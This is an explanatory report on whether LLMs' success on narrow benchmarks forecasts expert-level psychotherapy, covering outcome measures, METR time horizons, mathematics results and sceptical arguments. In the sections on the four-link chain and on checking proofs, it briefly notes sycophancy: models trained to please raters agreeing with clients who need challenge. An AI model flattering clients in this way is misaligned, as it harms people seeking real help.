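# Can AI's success on narrow tasks forecast whether it will match human experts? The test case of psychotherapy

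## The inference in question, and how therapy is judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now equal or beat trained people on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. This report focuses on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can converse and carry out tasks. A typical benchmark item is a narrow task, with a fixed input and an agreed way to score the answer. But much professional work is open-ended. A lawyer, a teacher or a therapist has to find out what the client needs, adjust over weeks or months, and take responsibility for results that can't be checked against an answer key. People still use benchmark results to predict when AI will reach expert parity, meaning performance equal to that of trained professionals on some stated measure.

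Psychotherapy is a useful case for testing that kind of prediction. Therapy is mostly talk, which LLMs produce well, and clinical researchers have spent decades measuring whether patients get better, so researchers can check forecasts from test scores against results in patients. People's use of LLMs for psychological support has also grown faster than the evidence on whether it helps. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine in which 2.8% had turned to an LLM for such support, not far below the 3.9% who had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist.

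People have seen therapeutic promise in conversational success since the first chatbot. ELIZA, which Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA*, found keywords in a typed sentence and turned the sentence back on the user as a non-directive therapist might, although Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that its purpose was research into human-machine conversation. That same year, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), who had built a conversational program for patients, predicted in *A computer method of psychotherapy* that one computer could handle several hundred patients an hour once further work had made the method fit for clinical use. The Open University quotes this passage in its short history of AI.

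Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the task force behind the DSM-IV manual of mental disorders, openly makes the modern version of the argument. In *Will Computers Replace Psychotherapists?*, he gives the examples of chess, Go, medical diagnosis and programming, and concludes that computers will come to do virtually everything people do, including most therapy. In *Warning*, Frances (2025) makes a narrower forecast that chatbots will win most of the healthier patients and human therapists will keep the severe and chaotic cases. He acknowledges in that paper that these predictions rest mostly on intuition and experience.

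### A chain with four links

The inference runs from a high test score to competence in the domain, then to good performance with real clients, then to better outcomes for those clients, and finally to outcomes at least as good as a professional's. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. A model may answer exam questions about panic disorder correctly because its training text contained similar ones, in which case the exam lacks construct validity (it does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure). A system that handles simulated clients well may fail to keep a real client who types three words an evening and stops logging in after ten days. A well-conducted session may not reduce a client's depression. And a client who improves with a chatbot might have improved more with a professional.

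Suppose that the four links are independent and that each has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so someone who finds each link this likely should still think the whole argument is more likely to fail than to hold. For the whole argument to reach 80%, each link would need a chance of about 95%.

In practice the links depend on one another, which can push the total above or below 41%. A more capable model probably does better at several stages for the same reasons, so success at one makes success at the next more likely. If the four links always held or failed together, the total would be 80%. But some ways of strengthening one link weaken another. Training a model to please the people who rate its replies may raise its session scores but also make it agree with clients who need a challenge. Schuster and colleagues list this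 tendency, known as sycophancy, among the limitations of current models. In the worst case, where no two links ever fail together, four links at 80% give a total of only 20%. The total could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and only evidence about the particular links can narrow that range.

The calculation also applies only to the argument from benchmark scores, not to whether a chatbot helps its clients. Unguided internet programs that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on patterns of thought and behaviour, have helped some people without any benchmark score to support their use. A chatbot could likewise help its clients even if a step in the argument fails.

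### What it would mean to match a therapist

People who claim that an AI matches a therapist may mean different things. The least demanding claim is that raters or clients score the AI and the human equally on a single session. Testing a claim about average symptom change takes weeks of treatment and a measure of how clients feel at the end. A stronger claim still is that results are equal for every kind of client, which can be false even when the averages are equal. In an invented example, 90 of 100 clients have mild depression and 10 have severe depression. With the AI, the mild cases improve by 6 points on a symptom scale and the severe cases do not improve. With a therapist, the mild cases improve by 5 points and the severe cases by 9. The average improvement is 5.4 points in both groups, even though only the therapist helped the clients with severe depression.

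The whole job involves more than any of these tasks. A therapist assesses the client, works out what is keeping the problem going (the case formulation), carries out the treatment over months, handles any crises, and refers people on when someone else should treat them.

Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, argues that AI and human therapy would not be interchangeable even if they had equal effects on symptoms. Human services see people in acute crisis, stable people who want long-term change, and people who want only information or a few skills, whereas chatbot trials have mostly enrolled people with mild to moderate depression and anxiety. Kabrel also wants evidence that clients keep using the system outside a trial, that improvements last, that the system can repair a strained relationship with a client, and that clients develop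 capacities, such as the capacity for close friendship, that symptom questionnaires do not record.

Many human therapists would not meet some of the standards on that list. Kabrel concedes that not every human therapy produces deep personal change. The argument also cites the licensing of therapists, which is better evidence of accountability than of skill. The point about severity is harder to answer, because a good result in mild depression is weak evidence about psychosis or suicidal crisis, where the therapist's task is different and a mistake can be fatal.

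### How researchers measure a course of therapy

A course of CBT for depression often consists of 8 to 20 weekly sessions of about fifty minutes. It opens with an assessment and a formulation. After that, most sessions include a mood check, an agenda, a homework review, work on one or two problems, and new homework, roughly in that order. Early work is often behavioural, such as scheduling activities the client has dropped. Later, the client and therapist examine particular thoughts ("my colleagues think I'm useless") through Socratic questioning, in which the therapist asks for evidence and alternatives instead of supplying them. They then move to the underlying beliefs, and the last sessions focus on preventing relapse.

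Trained raters judge the quality of a session by listening to a recording and filling in the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). It has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, covering skills such as setting an agenda, collaborating with the client and using homework. Researchers commonly treat a total of 40 out of 66 as the threshold for competence. Questionnaires such as the Working Alliance Inventory measure the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025) treats this alliance as the core of what different therapies share. These instruments measure how the therapy went, and a client can be no less depressed even when they rate the alliance highly and an expert would rate the session highly.

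The PHQ-9 is the usual questionnaire for depression. Clients rate nine symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven items and a top score of 21. Neither score is a diagnosis. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identifies 71% to 87% of people with major depression, according to the validation figures in *Online-delivered 'Teaching Recovery Techniques' for young people with PTSD symptoms* (2026).

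Whether a client counts as improved depends on the rule used. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression* gives two common rules. One requires the score to fall by at least five points, and the other requires it to fall by half and end below 10. A client who goes from 20 to 14 has improved only under the first rule.

Scores also fall without treatment, partly because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Researchers therefore run randomised trials, which assign people by chance to the treatment or to a comparator, such as a waiting list, a workbook or a human therapist. They usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. If the chatbot group ends 3 PHQ-9 points below the comparator group and the standard deviation is 5, the effect size is 3 ÷ 5,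 or 0.6. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average person in the chatbot group is then doing better than about 73% of the comparator group. The effect size also depends on how much scores vary. In a trial that admits a narrower range of patients, with a standard deviation of 4, the same 3-point difference gives an effect size of 0.75.

The choice of comparator can change both the size and the sign of an effect. Suppose, with invented figures again, that average scores fall by 2 points on a waiting list, 4 with a workbook, 5 with a chatbot and 8 with a therapist, all with a standard deviation of 5. The chatbot's effect size is 0.6 against the waiting list, 0.2 against the workbook and −0.6 against the therapist. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (2026) cites a pooled effect of 0.6 to 0.7 across 15 chatbot trials, and effects of 0.63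 to 0.90 in a trial of a generative chatbot. These figures alone don't show how close the chatbots came to a therapist. In September 2025 Kabrel found no trial comparing AI and human therapy under equivalent conditions.

Small direct comparisons can also mislead. Suppose 25 people see a therapist, 25 use a chatbot, and both groups end with the same average PHQ-9 score. With a standard deviation of 5, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points either way, so the chatbot could be nearly 3 points worse. To avoid this problem, investigators running a non-inferiority trial decide in advance on the largest deficit they would accept, say 2 points, and enrol enough people to rule out anything larger.

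Kabrel asks for trials of that kind, with follow-up of at least 6 to 12 months. Chatbot trials have often stopped at 6 to 8 weeks. High expectations of an impressive machine may be enough to make people feel better, so Kabrel also proposes a control chatbot that converses but leaves out the therapeutic techniques.

### Five levels between an exam and a treatment

Session ratings and trials assess systems that already conduct some form of therapy. Most benchmarks test much earlier abilities. Schuster and colleagues set out five levels of ability on the way from answering exam questions to treating people without supervision.

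| Level | What the system can do | How long it stays coherent | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | Answer exam questions, explain a disorder, analyse simple text | No span of time involved | No therapy takes place |
| 2. Elementary | Carry out single techniques in live dialogue, such as Socratic questioning or activity planning | One session | Therapist runs the treatment and uses the system as a tool |
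| 3. Integration | Link techniques across sessions, form a basic picture of the case, flag risk early | Weeks | Continuous oversight |
| 4. Saturation | Conduct most of a standard treatment, adapt the plan, call for help when unsure | Months | Occasional, for crises and unusual cases |
| 5. Mastery | Treat almost all cases, rare and extreme ones included | The whole course of care, or parts of a life history | None, in theory |

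Moving from level 1 to level 3 changes the kind of task. A level 3 system has to remember, for example, that a client goes running with a partner on Wednesdays, plan the next activity around that, and notice two weeks later that the plan has stalled. It also needs the client's effort. Earlier schemes borrowed their levels from self-driving cars, but Schuster and colleagues object that a therapy client, unlike a passenger, cannot sit idle.

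Their paper treats level 1 as largely mature for constrained tasks, places present-day AI agents at level 2 with level 3 just beginning, and calls level 5 purely hypothetical with current technology. These placements may already be too low, because the manuscript reached the journal in January 2026 and its examples are models of the GPT-5 generation. The paper also defines the levels in words rather than by scores, so two readers could place the same system at different levels.

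Even reaching level 5 would not show that a system helps clients as much as a therapist does, because the levels describe technical ability, which Schuster and colleagues distinguish from clinical effectiveness. A system might deliver every technique correctly and its clients might still do less well than a therapist's, perhaps because people do not feel bound to a program as they do to another person. Based on research on internet-based CBT, Schuster and colleagues expect treatment with a human guide to remain more effective for the foreseeable future, though they leave open whether a fully autonomous system could catch up.

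Most research so far is near the bottom of this ladder. Schuster and colleagues list eleven mental health benchmarks and describe only one as covering several sessions. Arthur Bran Herbener, a psychology researcher at Aarhus University, similarly complains in PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that earlier work mostly had chatbots write brief replies or short excerpts of sessions, often for a narrow set of client problems.

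Reviews of the wider literature show the same imbalance. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found 66 studies of general-purpose LLMs, of which 37 used vignettes or simulations, 22 used existing data and 7 collected data live. It excluded models that developers had adapted for therapy, and therefore the trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots. Of the 55 papers in *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (2025), 37 tested technical feasibility and 4 looked at effects on treatment. Only 2 of those 4 included patients with a diagnosis.

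## The case that narrow successes foretell expert ability

Most research on AI therapy has tested isolated skills, so people who expect AI to match therapists have to argue from how fast AI is improving. Progress on many tests has been regular for years, and they trust that trend more than intuitions about what machines can't do. Sceptics have often named something AI would not manage and had to withdraw the claim a year or two later. Scores on different tests also tend to rise together, so progress in programming is some reason to expect progress in clinical reasoning. On this view, a profession such as therapy is a set of tasks, and a system that learns to do each of them as well as a professional will eventually be able to do the job.

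### Mathematics as a precedent

Mathematics is the best example of narrow success leading to expert work. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, were too hard for AI to solve in real time. A month later a general-purpose OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or software tools. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%.

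Contest problems have known solutions, so solving them may not show that a model can do research. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list, then retracted the claim. The model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, according to SoylentNews. Soon afterwards the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved a genuinely open problem without human help, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

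Much larger results followed in 2026. In September OpenAI released a 166-page AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released 722 manuscripts after giving its model about 4,000 problems. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model did the work, mostly from a single prompt, and took an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found.

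Later that month OpenAI's models proved Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how long a wave can stay sharply focused. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The models finished it on October 18, and the next day it passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that by late November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

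AI went from a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months. Experts had allowed much more time. In a 2025 survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Those problems include Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. In mathematics, then, contest scores that seemed to show only skill at puzzles were an early sign of research ability.

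### Proofs can be checked

Therapists can reply that a computer can check a proof, but nothing can check a therapy session in the same way. This matters in training because developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Checking also matters after training. Most of the 4,000 problems probably yielded nothing, but a failed proof wastes only computing time, while a client loses several months to a failed course of therapy.

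The signal is much weaker in therapy than in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can reliably check a single attempt. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot leaves clients one PHQ-9 point better off than the old version, and scores have a standard deviation of 5. By a rough calculation, a trial with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 390 clients on each version, and the developer has to wait until treatment ends for the result.

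The reply is not conclusive, because the olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose and three former olympiad winners graded them. Tao had doubted that AI could write such proofs because nobody could hire enough people to grade them for training. OpenAI found a way round this problem, so progress had already spread beyond answers that a computer can mark. Therapy also produces some feedback, such as weekly questionnaires and session ratings, and a popular chatbot could gather 780 outcomes quickly. But the fastest feedback, whether the client liked the chatbot's response, also encourages sycophancy.

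Mathematics also gives some support to the therapists. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier-Stokes proof is correct but have learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that "the paper is not written for humans". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen later found that the computer-checked version did not match the written paper, although Hansen thinks it does contain a valid solution. The models were better at finding proofs than at explaining them to people, and a therapist's work is closer to explaining.

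### How METR measures progress

The best-known evidence that progress is steady enough to extrapolate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

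In the fitted curve, the odds of success equal (h ÷ t) raised to the power β, where h is the horizon, t is the time a human needs and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, a model's odds on an eight-hour task are 2 ÷ 8, or one to four, which is a 20% chance. On a half-hour task the odds are four to one, an 80% chance. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

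METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the period since 2019 and at 130.8 days since 2023.

Comparing individual models gives a similar result. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 140 days on average.

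METR's test can no longer measure the newest models precisely. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few to establish its upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

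### Other fields and messier work

None of METR's main tasks resembles therapy. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks also suit someone with no background knowledge of the project, such as a new hire, whereas a therapist in the tenth session with a client relies heavily on what happened in the first nine.

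Agents also do worse on messy tasks, which have features of real work such as unclear goals or other people to deal with. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in METR's 2025 data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. For real work inside AI companies, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest.

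People who extrapolate can answer that exponential growth would close even a large gap quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at 131 days each would take roughly 660 days. But this assumes that AI improves as fast at messy work as at the benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At these low success rates, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. The higher rate matters more for therapy, because a client can't discard a failed attempt the way a researcher can.

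### Whether the doubling will continue

METR's trend may also flatten. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, to METR's data on 15 leading models. The curve's steepest point fell on June 6, 2025, which has already passed. The curve fitted the measured horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. However, that comparison is biased toward the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted a straight line to their logarithms.

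Later results rule out this simple version. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. In this version, that point came two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling would be below about five hours. Six months after GPT-5, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours.

A second model from the same paper is harder to dismiss. In it, a system's ability is its basic ability multiplied by the gain from training it to reason step by step, and each of the two follows its own S-curve. The product can look exponential for years if a new technique takes off as an old one levels off. If the model is right, the trend will last only as long as developers keep finding new techniques. They have so far, which is some reason to expect more but no guarantee. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say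 they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are.

Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks AI can do need not rise steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

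### Thirteen competencies and a 135-day doubling time

The most direct application of this reasoning to therapy is an unreviewed preprint, *Clinical Scenario Planning for Professional Futures*. Allan and Martin (2026) divide clinical psychology into 13 competencies, use about 30 studies to compare AI with human performance on each, and assume that AI capability doubles every 135 days. They conclude that AI will reach parity in at least three competencies by 2026 (session management, outcome monitoring and CBT that follows a set protocol) and in ten by 2030. They predict that AI will still fall short beyond 2036 in two: clinical judgment with complex case formulation, and deep relational work.

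The time needed to close a gap is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. An eightfold gap needs three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), so at 135 days per doubling it closes in 405 days. The table gives the results for the four doubling times that Allan and Martin test. The last column shows the largest gap that would close between the preprint's submission in February 2026 and the start of 2030.

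| Doubling time | Time to close an eightfold gap | Largest gap closed by the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 270 days | about 50,000-fold |
| 135 days | 405 days | about 1,350-fold |
| 180 days | 540 days | about 220-fold |
| 240 days | 720 days | about 58-fold |

Allan and Martin call their result robust because between 6 and 11 competencies reach parity by 2030 under all four of their assumed doubling times. But all four imply exponential growth and differ only in its speed. In the same preprint, they give a 45% probability to a scenario in which AI capability plateaus, which none of the four doubling times represents.

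The two exceptions don't fit the growth model either. At one doubling every 135 days, today's gap would have to be about 100 million-fold for a competency to still fall short of parity at the start of 2036. No one could measure a difference of that size in clinical skill. The exceptions seem to depend instead on what Allan and Martin call theoretical barriers, including embodiment and authentic vulnerability. These barriers may be real, but believers in the trend say AI keeps overtaking fixed limits of this kind.

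A more basic problem is that it's unclear what "eightfold" would mean for case formulation. Clinical rating scales can't be used to measure it because they have a maximum score. For example, a session that scores 20 on the CTRS can't score eight times higher, because the top score is 66.

One possible unit is the time a task takes a human, which METR uses. By this measure, a system that can formulate cases that take a clinician half an hour would be eight times short of an expert who can formulate cases that take four hours. Researchers could build such a test from written case files, but they would need a way to decide which formulations are right, and good clinicians often disagree. Time may also be a poor guide to difficulty, since a file can take four hours because it is long, and one that takes twenty minutes can contain a detail that most readers miss. Fithian's result suggests that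 even in software, doubling the time a task takes does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount.

The gap would be better measured in errors. If a system's formulations sent treatment in the wrong direction in 40% of cases and an expert's did so in 5%, the system would make this mistake eight times as often, a difference that matters to clients. To measure these rates, researchers would have to treat clients according to each formulation and follow the results. They would then have to repeat this with several generations of AI to learn how fast the error rate was halving. Until then, the 135-day figure has no demonstrated connection with case formulation.

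Even with a meaningful unit, we would still be uncertain what time horizon AI needs to match human experts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in their own earlier use of time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding, the field that METR measures best. They don't know what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would.

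### Forecasts of AI that matches experts at nearly everything

Some forecasters expect AI to match experts across most professions, which would include therapy. The boldest recent estimate came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

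Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now extrapolate from several measures, including the quality of AI's research judgment and the productivity gains that staff report. Most of these extrapolations give dates in 2027, while the one based on productivity gains gives mid-2028.

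A much larger group gives a date decades away. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Without that assumption, an expert with these median views would give even odds of it arriving by the late 2050s.

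The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. Timing explains some of the gap, because the panel answered in April and May, before the large mathematical results and METR's Anthropic report. The panel has also tended to underestimate AI. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

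Most of the disagreement is probably about feedback. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further, and they expect other fields to follow soon after. If this loop is weak, or if other professions depend on knowledge that faster AI research can't supply, a date decades away is easier to defend. Some people who take the loop seriously are still more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

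The forecast for 2027 is based on AI research and software. It covers therapy only because therapy is among "virtually all tasks". A superhuman researcher might design a much better therapy chatbot within days, but clients would still need weeks or months to recover. If that researcher arrived in mid-2027 and a trial with the twelve months of follow-up that Kabrel wants began the same day, nobody would know the result before the second half of 2028.

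## The case that narrow successes do not add up to expertise

Forecasters who expect AI to match therapists treat each new success on a narrow task as progress towards that result. Sceptics doubt this, but they often switch between two claims without distinguishing them. The stronger claim is that success on narrow tasks is no evidence that AI will match human experts. The weaker claim is that it is some evidence, but much less than it seems.

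An invented example shows the difference between weak evidence and worthless evidence. Suppose we think a system has a 20% chance of being able to conduct a competent session with a real client, and we then give it a written exam that 95% of competent systems pass. If only 10% of incompetent systems pass, a pass raises the chance of competence to 70%. If 60% of them pass, the chance rises to 28%, and if 95% of them pass, it stays at 20%. A pass is worthless only if incompetent systems pass as often as competent ones, or if we were already certain whether the system was competent. Most sceptical arguments give reasons to think that incompetent systems often pass, which makes a pass weak evidence but leaves it some value.

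### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The oldest of these arguments comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, described a pattern of quick success on simple tasks, followed by bold forecasts and then a stall. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the program Simon had helped to write. Another program proved textbook theorems in geometry, and its creator wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but machines were not doing so by then. In translation, researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary, but government agencies then spent about $16 million without getting a program that could reliably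 choose a word's meaning from its context.

Dreyfus compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. The early programs did well on problems with explicit rules, such as checkers and simple logic. Everyday activities such as speaking a language depend on context that nobody has spelled out, and Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do them at all. He considered chess and Go only slightly more promising.

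In 2012 Dreyfus restated the argument as the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that all work since the first programs lies on "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement counts as a step forward. By then a monkey had replaced the man in the tree, in a version Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart.

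Paul Armer, one of the optimists whom Dreyfus criticised in 1965, had already replied that even if machines had a limit, there was no evidence that they were close to it. Later progress has supported Armer, as computers now translate well and beat the best players at chess and Go. Dreyfus was partly right about translation, because the breakthrough came from neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, not from better versions of the rule-based programs he had criticised. But those networks run on digital computers, which he had ruled out. Chess is stronger evidence against him, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by fast search, the method he expected to fail.

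A later assessment, *AI prediction case study 2*, concludes that computer scientists in 1965 should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be right and watched for further stalls. That advice is still sensible, because one early success is weak evidence of how far a method can go. A long run of successes on harder and harder tasks is stronger evidence, although a method can make progress for a long time and still fall short of expertise.

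### Whether narrow and general ability share a scale

Mitchell sees the first-step fallacy in claims about newer systems. Companies and journalists hailed Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, because narrow systems lack common sense, meaning basic knowledge of objects, causes and people, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. A system without common sense can still score well by learning shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the data that happen to give the right answers.

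Mitchell also warns that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, journalists announce that computers read better than humans. A therapy benchmark could mislead in the same way if its "empathy" score mostly reflected how often replies contained sympathetic phrases.

Mitchell's argument fits Deep Blue, which could only play chess, better than it fits today's models. A single LLM can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. Some of Mitchell's examples are also out of date. The 2021 paper lists conversation among the hardest challenges for machines and opens with the failure of self-driving cars to arrive by 2020. Chatbots were conversing fluently within two years. Self-driving cars came later than predicted, but AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reports that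 they are now on the road and much safer than human drivers.

Mitchell's doubts about common sense therefore count more against predictions that AI will match experts soon than against its eventual success. The paper also argues that human intelligence may be inseparable from emotion, a body and a social life. If so, the difference between human and machine intelligence is likely to show in therapy. But findings about how people think don't establish that a machine has to think the same way to get the same result.

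### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that our senses and muscles have evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is recent and seems difficult only because we are bad at it. Applied to therapy, Moravec's paradox suggests that it is harder to build a machine that notices a client has gone quiet than one that passes a licensing exam.

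Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote the *Fact checking* essay, objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers instead talk about the tasks that interest them and ignore those that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

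This selection alone can produce the paradox. Imagine 400 tasks: 100 easy for both people and machines, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people and 100 easy only for machines. Across all 400, knowing whether a task is hard for people doesn't help us predict whether it is hard for machines. But if we leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

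Moravec's paradox has also failed as a forecast. People cited computer vision as an example until about 2012, when neural networks rapidly got better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec published his book.

Narayanan, still a sceptic, thinks the important difference is between closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and feedback is immediate, and open ones such as law, where nobody can quickly grade millions of arguments. He considers superhuman reasoning in open domains a myth, but admits that a breakthrough could prove him wrong. The year's results in mathematics don't settle whether he is right, because proofs can be checked. For therapy, this distinction is a better reason for caution than Moravec's paradox, since it explains why success in one kind of work may be weak evidence about another.

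### What an exam takes for granted

No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that a test score matters only for what we can infer from it. A licensing exam for therapists doesn't need to ask whether candidates can remember last week's conversation or tell when someone is confused, because nearly all of them can, and the questions wouldn't separate good candidates from bad ones. We assume candidates have these abilities and test the ones in which they differ.

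Knowledge and practical skill also tend to go together in people because they often have the same cause. A student who studied hard for the exam probably also worked hard in supervised practice. A model can learn the exam material from text without seeing a client, so the same score is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

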